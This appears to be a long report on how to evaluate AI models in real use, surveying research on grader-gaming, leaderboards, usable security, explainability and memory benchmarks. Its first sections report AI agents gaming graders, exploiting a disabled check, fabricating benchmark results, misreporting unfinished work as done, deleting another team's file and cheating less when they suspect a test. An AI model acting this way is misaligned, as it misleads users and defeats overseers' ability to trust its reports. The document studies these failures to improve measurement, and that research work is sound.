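Developers also use paid evaluators and automatic graders in place of users. These can check more carefully than a user clicking a button, but a model can still learn to satisfy them without doing the task.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems, using a reward meant to reflect human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models learned to invent evidence and build consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote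 code that could pass evaluators' simple checks while failing in other cases, and that was often harder to read.

Measured by approval rate, this would have looked like progress. The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool, but users of an AI product are often in a hurry too, and most have less reason to check.

A model might raise its scores without serving users better because training reinforced certain habits, or because it learned to work out what the grader rewards. These two causes are hard to tell apart, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

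Researchers wrote two matching sets of artificial documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same coding task, which could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the grader's preference doesn't influence the model, both copies should behave much the same or follow the leadership's preference. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

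Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

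The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences when these differed from those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, training made comparatively little difference.

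In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These experiments show that a model can score highly with a grader even if it would disregard the user's interests when the grader appeared to prefer something else. They don't show how the released o3 behaved, because it also had safety training.

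### Making unfinished work look finished

When people delegate work to an AI agent, its final report is a large part of the user experience. If the agent reports that the work is done, many will accept that and move on. Experiments in 2026 examined why agents report unfinished work as done.

In one experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a dashboard chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. They told the model to mark the work as ready for review if it succeeded and to undo its changes if it failed. An automatic check that would normally have caught a failure was temporarily switched off. In one run, the model reached 143 milliseconds by changing the chart's appearance, marked the work as ready and didn't mention the change in its description. Its written reasoning included the point that the check wouldn't catch this.

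The researchers then reran the model many times from a point just before that decision. When they inserted a message that the check was working again, this kind of cheating disappeared. A similar message that the check was still off had little effect, so the model was responding to the oversight and not just to a reminder of the requirement. The original behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs, so the result shows that beliefs about oversight can drive cheating, but it doesn't show how often they do.

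A second run looked similar but had a different cause. The computer was under heavy load, so its timings varied widely, though none fell below 150 milliseconds. The model concluded that the timings were unreliable, made optimistic estimates just under the limit, and marked the work as ready. This time, a message that the check was working again did not stop it. The model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 runs without the message and 55 of 57 with it, often reasoning that the check could determine whether it was.

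The report misled the reader by giving a benchmark result that the model had never obtained, and a similar fabrication appeared in 38 of 100 repeats. This looks more like wishful thinking than an attempt to avoid getting caught. The model's reasoning contained no plan to deceive anyone, so an evaluator who read it looking for bad intentions would have missed the problem.

Other models were more openly deceptive. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to find a secret number from noisy hints, but left the number in a file the model could read. When they also asked it to summarise its method, it gave a misleading summary in 46 of the 50 runs in which it cheated, typically describing a careful search. In a separate programming task, the model acknowledged in its private reasoning that its work was incomplete or incorrect in 92% of cases, but told the user so in only 33%.

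The scoring rule also mattered. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote in the expected answers to a faulty test more often when passing five of six tests earned no credit than when it earned partial credit. A completion rate that counts only fully finished tasks may encourage agents to hide small failures.

Both of DeepSeek's runs count as gaming, but they call for different remedies. More oversight stopped the model from exploiting the missing check. Preventing the wishful estimates would require a reliable measurement and a rule that the agent must report it.

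### Winning a public vote

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models by public vote. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Anonymity prevents people from voting for a favourite brand, but companies can still tune their models to voters' tastes.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the Arena, putting it in second place. The model with that score was an experimental chat version that gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji. The votes for it may have been sincere, but people couldn't download it. When the Arena's operators added the version that Meta had released for download, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned that the high-scoring version was experimental, but the operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and they changed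 their policy.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores partly rewards luck (the regressional mechanism). To show how much chance affects scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one of the paper's experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so this doesn't directly show how many more human votes the model would win. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies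 they criticised.

The operators disputed parts of the analysis, including a simulation of how much private testing could raise a score. They also argued that any company could submit models for testing, and that the process wasn't unfair to others if one company submitted more. In their view, the Arena exists to find out which version people prefer.

Both sides are partly right. If the operators collect enough new votes after a release, the advantage of having picked a lucky version shrinks, but the advantage of having picked the version that best suits the voters' tastes remains. Whether picking a version to suit voters is gaming depends on whether their tastes match what helps people. The operators had already found a way to estimate part of the difference between the two for length and formatting.

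Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) describe it in *Does Style Matter?* The Arena normally estimates a strength for each model, *a* and *b*, so that the chance of the first beating the second is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The adjustment adds terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄)).

Here the *s* terms measure differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and the weights *w* come from the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only *a* and *b*, so a model gets no credit for votes that the formula attributes to style. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation on the scale used for length would win about 56% of the time.

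After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style had therefore affected the models' order as well as their scores. But the adjustment relies on a correlation, so if better models write longer answers because they explain more, it can remove some of the credit they deserve. It also doesn't correct for flattery.

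### Why ratings are still useful, and how much newer models cheat

Evaluators should still take account of what users say. Even after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared visitors' votes with experts' judgements of the same answers. Visitors agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, not far below the 79% to 90% agreement between experts. The comparison paired a strong model with weaker ones, which makes agreement easier, but the votes clearly reflected more than noise or a taste for emoji. These results also fit Gao and colleagues' curve, on which optimising for approval improves quality for a while before it does harm.

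There is also good evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public record of its results on 1 December 2026. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, researchers tested 20 models to see how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

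| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain, but a gap between 4% and 50% is too large to come from that uncertainty. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

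The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), blames cheating and sycophancy on training that relentlessly optimises for measures like user approval, engagement and completion rates. His argument fits the GPT-4o case well, but the almost eightyfold difference in cheating rates among leading models suggests that such training doesn't inevitably produce cheating.

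A low rate in Gray Swan's test still doesn't guarantee honest behaviour elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment and calls it very tentative. peralice added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model recognises a test without being told, its score may make it look more honest than it is.

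Agents may also cheat more in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

A test of cheating also does not cover everything that can inflate a user's rating. In Gray Swan's separate tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

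Data from ordinary use is scarcer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent removed a failing test it was supposed to convert, then gave the user a summary with a tick next to "Integration Tests Converted".

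## What changes when quality is measured during a core task?

Zhang examined sessions in which people were doing their own work and found coding agents misreporting their success. Under the core-task provision, evaluators take their scores from sessions like these.

Measuring quality during a core task can avoid two problems with a separate test. A separate test draws people's attention to what it measures, so they may behave differently from usual. It also gives the system or its developer something recognisable to prepare for. Suppose an assistant underlines the claims it is least sure of, and an evaluator wants to know whether this helps people avoid mistakes. If the evaluator asks volunteers to check an answer for errors, most will look hard at the underlined claims, because checking is their whole task. Someone using the assistant to write a hurried letter to their landlord may not look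 at them at all. A developer who knows what the test contains can also make sure the underlining works well on that sort of answer.

### When safety is not the user's goal

Computer security researchers faced the attention problem early. Whitten and Tygar (1999) pointed out in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* that people don't generally sit down at a computer to manage their security. They want to send an email or download a program, and to be protected while they do it. If researchers ask participants to do a security task that would never have occurred to them in real life, the test can't show whether the software would have made them think of it.

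Whitten and Tygar's own study of PGP 5.0, an email encryption program, avoided only part of this problem. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. Only four signed and encrypted it correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the program had encrypted it. But the instructions asked for a signed and encrypted message, so nobody had to realise that it needed protection. The person running the test, posing as a member of the campaign, also emailed hints to participants who went wrong. Fewer than four would therefore probably have succeeded alone.

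People also persist longer in a test than they would in real use. BuzzFeed News reported that in a later study of another encryption tool, several participants said they would have given up much sooner in the real world. One said they would have stopped after five minutes.

The role-playing experiment *Phishing for the Truth* isolated the effect of attention. Researchers asked 117 people to manage 50 emails, including some phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away something valuable. They told only half of the participants that the study was about phishing. Those participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They had become better at telling phishing from real emails, not just more suspicious of everything, which an evaluator could have detected by counting false alarms. An evaluator could not tell from their scores that they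 might not take the same care on an ordinary day.

The most instructive of these studies, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), used real bank accounts. The researchers asked 67 customers of one bank to do small online tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. To complete each of the last three tasks, the customers had to log in despite a clue that the page might be fake. First the researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, then the picture each customer had chosen, which the bank normally showed above the password box. Finally they replaced the login page with a browser warning that advised against continuing.

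One group played a doctor with a made-up account. A second group played the same role but was given an extra paragraph saying the doctor cared about keeping his password safe. The third group used their own accounts. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway, leaving out those whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm.

| Clue | Playing a role | Playing a role concerned about security | Own account |
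|---|---|---|---|
| No signs of a secure connection | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

The security picture protected almost nobody in use, though customers would presumably have given encouraging answers if a bank had asked them whether they knew what it was for.

People using their own accounts were significantly more careful than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time), but not significantly more careful than the first role-playing group alone. So an artificial test can also make people less careful than usual, because any loss would fall on a fictional doctor.

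The paragraph about security had no detectable effect, which complicates the argument about attention. Schechter and colleagues suggest that it may have been too subtle, or that the longer instructions strengthened the role-playing effect. Together with the phishing experiment, this suggests that results depend on how directly a test draws attention to what it measures. Drawing attention to a risk and removing the stakes can bias results in opposite directions, so no standard correction will turn a test result into an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

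Even the third group, who used their own accounts, weren't quite doing a core task, because they were running errands that someone else had set, in a Harvard classroom, for $25. They may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching, or less careful because a university felt safe. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that taking part in research had biased the results, which therefore overestimate how often people ignore such indicators in real life. That objection applies more to the absolute rates than to the comparison between groups, since all the participants knew they were in a study.

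### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

Attention causes similar trouble in research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system reached its decision. Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the AI's decision from it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this prediction task with the kind of decision explanations are meant to help with.

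Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people gave their own answers, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The AI was a simulation with deliberate mistakes. For half of the questions, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

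| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Giving one's own answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Of the people predicting, 62% preferred the version with similar meals, while 63% of the people deciding preferred the list of ingredients. The prediction task also failed to show the most important difference, which is that people shown similar meals were much better at overruling bad advice. An evaluator who used only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy and might have chosen the similar meals because people liked them. That is the better version, but the evaluator would have chosen it because of a preference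 that reversed when people had to make decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. The researchers didn't measure attention directly, so this is a conjecture, though a small third study supports it. Eleven people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations seems to have made people study them more closely.

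*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes tests with the intended users in the intended setting as rare, finds flaws in the design of the few that exist, and warns that simplified experiments may overestimate how well explanations work. Researchers also still use prediction tasks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) mainly measures how many of 20 AI decisions each participant predicts correctly. The paper accepts that such results don't necessarily carry over to people and AI working together, but defends prediction as a minimal requirement for an explanation. That is a reasonable use of a separate test, which can eliminate bad designs with little effort but can't reliably choose between two designs that both pass, as Buçinca's did.

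### A model alone and a model in use

Many benchmarks don't involve users. They give the model the full question and grade its answer, and a buyer can easily assume that users will get the same results.

A model can perform far better when tested alone than people do when they use it for the same task. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a randomised study, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some had help from a language model, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Neither medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted this.

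*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, to compare the accuracy of people alone, two models alone, and people who could chat with one of the models. GPT-4o alone beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between these models by their benchmark scores would have greatly overestimated how much more accurate its staff would be with the larger one.

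Only 34% of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. In 64% of those conversations, the model never gave the user the right answer. Often the user had asked a related but different question or left out information needed to solve the problem. People also improved on the models, especially the weaker one. With Llama, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%.

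Both models are old, and newer ones presumably handle vague questions better. A good assistant can ask for missing details. But a benchmark that always provides the full question doesn't reward asking, so optimising for it won't teach a model to ask.

*ChatBench* doesn't fully meet the core-task provision either. Chang and colleagues paid people to answer assigned questions, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer, and acknowledge that people who really want to know something may act differently.

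Because human participants are expensive, evaluators sometimes use a language model to play the user. Chang and colleagues found that a simulated user overestimated how well people would do, because it didn't make human mistakes. Training the simulated user on real conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to between 0.63 and 0.65, which still leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained.

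*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation on a much larger scale. Simulated teenagers and adults hold six-turn conversations with ten models, and another model judges the results against 809 metrics of helpful and harmful behaviour. In cases that experts also reviewed, the judge agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time. Simulation lets evaluators test far more situations than they could with volunteers. However, it measures how a model treats a simulated person, so it can't show whether a real person ends up better off.

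### Tests that a model or its maker can recognise

A simulated user may also lead the model to recognize that someone is testing it, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Developers report this in their own documents. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, describes increased signs of it.

Awareness distorts a score only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, and that recognition cuts its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, the drop that peralice got by telling Fable 5.2 about the test. Its measured cheating rate is then

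7*r* + 34(1 − *r*) per cent.

If the model recognises half of the tests, it appears to cheat 20.5% of the time. If it recognises nine out of ten, the rate falls to 9.7%. Two models that treat their users identically could therefore get very different scores because one is better at recognising tests.

Even if a model can't recognise a test, its maker can, and may enter a special version of the model, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena.

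If an evaluator instead draws a random sample of ordinary sessions after they have ended, neither the model nor the company can tell in advance which ones will count, so the only way to score well is to perform well in general. A model that suspected every conversation was a test would not distort this measurement, because it would do its best for every user. But the company must not know whose sessions the evaluator will use. If the evaluator relies on a panel of volunteers with identifiable accounts, the company could give those accounts a better version of the model.

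Measuring quality during real use does not correct a metric that rewards the wrong thing. The thumbs-up ratings behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update met the core-task provision, because people gave them during their own conversations. The model had learned to please people all the time, so it didn't need to recognise a test.

### How to measure without getting in the way

Product logs are the least intrusive source of data. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a shared testing system called FRAME (the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation) that would make heavy use of them. It would record whether people used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened, because a log may show that someone gave up without showing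 why. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios, and comparing them with the participants' sessions would show what real users change.

FRAME would produce its metrics outside the companies' own reporting, which would remove one opportunity for gaming. Participants could use the AI as they normally do, but they would work on scenarios that FRAME's members and sponsors design, partly to avoid exposing anyone to harm. Because participants wouldn't bring their own tasks, FRAME would only partly meet the core-task provision.

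Logs of people's own tasks can contain private information, such as diagnoses and passwords. Schechter and colleagues protected privacy by recording as little as possible. Their software recorded whether someone had submitted a password but never stored it, and participants reported only whether the number of pennies in their balance was odd or even. An evaluator of an AI assistant could similarly record that a user had cancelled an order without keeping the order itself.

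Consent is harder to reconcile with realism. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers, who sent students phishing emails without asking for their consent. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. The students behaved naturally because they didn't know about the study, and many said they felt angry and violated when they found out.

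Another option is to ask users a single question during the task, such as whether they have checked a figure. This kind of probe can reveal things a log doesn't record, but it interrupts people and may prompt them to check the figure, much as thinking aloud seems to have changed how people used Buçinca's explanations. An evaluator can measure the probe's effect by showing it to a random half of users and comparing what both halves do next. If the users who saw it start checking more often, their later behaviour no longer represents everyone else's.

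Noise is also a problem, because researchers can show people a wrong recommendation whenever they like in an experiment but have to wait for one in ordinary use. To distinguish a version where people overrule 48% of errors from one where they overrule 63%, an evaluator needs about 170 errors per version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). If one session in fifty contains an error, that means about 8,500 sessions per version, and someone has to identify the errors. Planting errors would reduce the number of sessions needed.

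Generative AI adds its own noise, because two people who type the same request can get different answers. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) review four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. They warn that researchers can mistake variation in the answers for a flaw in the interface. They recommend logging what the system did, including delays and hallucinations (plausible but false output), so that evaluators can tell a confusing button from a bad answer.

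Logs and probes also can't show how people would have managed without the system. That requires a comparison, ideally with access assigned at random. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had worked on studies of how AI affects human performance. Nearly all of those studies were randomised, and the median study had 110 participants.

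Several difficulties were specific to AI. A company may update its model during a study, and one expert described a model that began to refuse far more requests without any announced change. People in the control group can open another chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so their expectations affect the results. Making a study longer and closer to ordinary work makes it more realistic, but it also tends to make model changes and AI use in the control group more likely, which makes the groups harder to compare.

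One expert suggested a cheaper approach. Companies often release a product in stages because they can't give it to everybody at once. If server capacity or geography decides who gets it first, evaluators can compare early and late users almost as if they had been randomly assigned. This doesn't work if the most enthusiastic users get access first, because they would probably have done better anyway.

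### Who chooses the tasks

A company that chooses the core tasks for its own evaluation can choose easy ones. Suppose people bring an assistant 1,000 tasks. Of these, 700 are requests to rewrite an email, and it succeeds at 95% of them. The other 300 are billing disputes, and it succeeds at 60%. Its overall success rate is 84.5%. If the company builds the test so that only one task in twenty is a dispute, the score rises to 93.3% with no change to the product.

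Sampling from ordinary use takes this choice away from the company, but the company may still influence which tasks count. Of the 300 disputes, 120 fail. If the users in 100 of those failed disputes give up halfway and the metric counts only finished conversations, the score becomes 93.9%. The evaluator should therefore count every task a user starts, including those the assistant refuses or the user abandons.

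A random sample also contains few of the rare tasks where a mistake would be serious, such as a question about a drug overdose. The evaluator can sample these tasks more heavily and report their results separately, so that thousands of well-written emails don't hide those results.

Comparing two companies requires a fixed mix of tasks. Otherwise a company could raise its average by driving away people with difficult problems. The evaluator can measure each product's success rate for each kind of task, then apply the same weights to both. Those weights shouldn't come only from the products' own logs, because people stop bringing an assistant the tasks it does badly. Surveying people, including former users, about what they want help with would give better weights.

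Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and make it harder for one company to decide what counts. One suggested asking specialists and decision-makers before a study whether its tasks are good stand-ins for real ones. Recording in advance what each result implies would make it harder to explain away a bad score.

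Paskov and colleagues warn that such libraries may lead researchers to settle on what is easy to measure. A public library also gives developers a fixed set of tasks to train on, which brings back the problem of recognisable tests. A safer library would list the kinds of task and their weights, and evaluators would draw the actual cases from recent use.

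## What changes when the metric requires an action rather than recall?

An evaluator with a good sample of real tasks still has to decide what counts as passing. The easiest test is to ask a question, such as what the user is allergic to, and grade the answer, but answering correctly can be much easier than the behaviour the answer is supposed to indicate.

A recall question reveals what the evaluator wants. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) compares asking an agent which messaging platform a team uses with telling it to post an update in the team's channel. The question reveals that there is a fact to find and that it concerns a platform. The instruction doesn't mention platforms, so the agent has to realise that it needs to look something up. Rathi and colleagues consider this the hardest step, and a recall metric doesn't test it.

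The other reason is that people and systems can learn to repeat a phrase without learning to do what it describes. Many chatbots display a notice that they make mistakes and that users should check important information. Someone who has seen it every day for a year can repeat it in a survey and still paste the chatbot's next answer into a report unchecked. A metric that requires an action would count how often users catch a mistake.

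### Remembering only when asked

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested whether an assistant's recall scores predict how satisfied its users are. Over four months and 1,872 sessions, 40 people talked about whatever they liked with Luke, a diary chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini. They rated sessions from 1 to 7.

Luke always received a summary of earlier conversations. In some sessions it also received the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the earlier messages. In others, a search over the same messages picked out ten that seemed relevant. The researchers randomly assigned these seven conditions.

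They also ran the seven set-ups on three existing tests that ask direct questions about past conversations. Accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but users were no more satisfied, with average satisfaction in every condition within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only condition. The satisfaction analysis covers 1,270 sessions from 29 people and leaves out others, mainly nine who gave almost the same rating every time. The data rule out only effects larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. Because Luke always had the summary, they also don't show whether users would miss memory if it were removed altogether.

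Luke and the user also rarely referred explicitly to an earlier conversation. The researchers found 147 such moments, in about 3.5% of sessions, and built a new test from 72 that the user had started. In one, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model named the artists when asked directly, but its ordinary reply wished the user a peaceful moment without naming them.

Sumida and colleagues scored each case in three ways. They asked the model direct questions about the relevant facts (316 in total), checked whether the same facts appeared in its ordinary reply, and judged whether the reply as a whole showed any memory of the topic.

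| What Luke received besides the summary | Existing recall tests | Direct questions about the 72 moments | Facts used in the reply | Replies showing memory | Satisfaction (standard deviations from the user's average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% | 44.9% | 7.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Top 10% of messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | 5.6% | 25.0% | +0.05 |
| Top 50% | 65.9% | 72.4% | 7.2% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
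| All messages | 70.1% | 78.8% | 7.9% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Search of top 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 7.0% | 27.8% | +0.04 |
| Search of top 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 25.0% | −0.04 |
| Search of all messages | 63.7% | 62.2% | 7.3% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

With the full history, the model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly but used only 7.9% of the same facts in conversation. This gap somewhat overstates the problem, because Luke's instructions were to aim for one or two sentences, and even a friend with a perfect memory wouldn't list every artist. The 22.2% figure is fairer but still poor. Of the 72 replies, 39% offered generic sympathy and 24% included invented memories.

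Grading whether a reply uses a memory is harder than grading whether an answer is correct. The language model GPT-5.4-nano judged whether each reply showed memory. When two people made this kind of judgement, one found memory in 72% of replies and the other in 23%. Two new annotators, who worked through examples first, agreed on 79% of a sample of 56 replies. The automatic judge passed about as many replies as they did, but often different ones. A more lenient model passed 76% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, while GPT-5.4-nano passed 25%. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single percentage because the same judge scored them all.

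A developer could also game this score. The researchers added one line to the instructions, telling the model to mention specific details whenever the user referred to an earlier conversation. Scores rose in all seven conditions, including the one where the model had only the summary. The judge seems to have given the model credit for sounding as if it remembered.

Some evidence suggests that people like it when an AI uses its memory. In 48 sessions where the user had raised a memory, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. Showing this correlated with satisfaction at 0.29, compared with 0.03 for accuracy on direct questions. But the sessions came from only 16 people, and Luke showed that it remembered in just 11 sessions. The result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, or if a single session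 is classified differently. MemUse therefore gives good evidence that recall scores don't predict satisfaction, but only weak evidence that using memory does.

Newer models did better. With the full history, GPT-5.5 showed memory in 52% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37%, though extra history made little difference for them either. In another experiment, a separate step extracted the right details and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini. The model still left them out of its reply in 37 of 48 cases, so finding the information wasn't the main obstacle.

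### Requiring the assistant to act

In MemUse, using a memory still meant only saying something. DolphinBench grades what agents do in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and GitHub. In one task, Morgan, a fictional chief executive, mentions in January that they still go to Blue Bottle, a café, when they're out early enough. Later, Morgan says "I'm out early" and asks the agent to order a small latte for pickup. The agent passes if it orders from Blue Bottle.

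The instruction avoids phrases like "the usual place", which would prompt the agent to look for a preference. It still gives a small hint, because "out early" repeats Morgan's earlier words and a simple text search might find them. Rathi and colleagues accept that an instruction can contain a weaker hint than a question.

The benchmark has 600 tasks for three fictional workers, each with a simulated history of several years. The researchers accepted a task only if the agent passed it twice with the relevant messages and failed it twice without them. The runs without the messages matter because an agent can do the right thing by luck. If Blue Bottle were the only café in the app, for example, every agent would pass. Entrants must also report cost and delay, since an agent could otherwise score well by rereading the entire history for every request.

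The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with a memory system called Mem0, completed 70.67% of the tasks. The same model completed 65.67% with its agent software's built-in memory. It had passed every task when it had the right messages, so its failures probably come mostly from not storing or finding information. Mem0 made a larger difference with MiniMax M3, raising the score from 26.5% to 47.83%. Rathi and colleagues work for the company behind Mem0, so someone independent should repeat the ranking. But they published full records of every run, and a competitor's system came first with Claude Sonnet 5.

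*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 longer tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. An agent might buy a television in one session and a stand for it in the next, without a reminder of the television's size. Other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web, and working through derivations from mathematics and physics papers. Average success ranged from 9% to 20% across the models and memory systems, and practically none of the group trips succeeded. By contrast, He and colleagues say current agents score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, an older test with questions about long artificial conversations.

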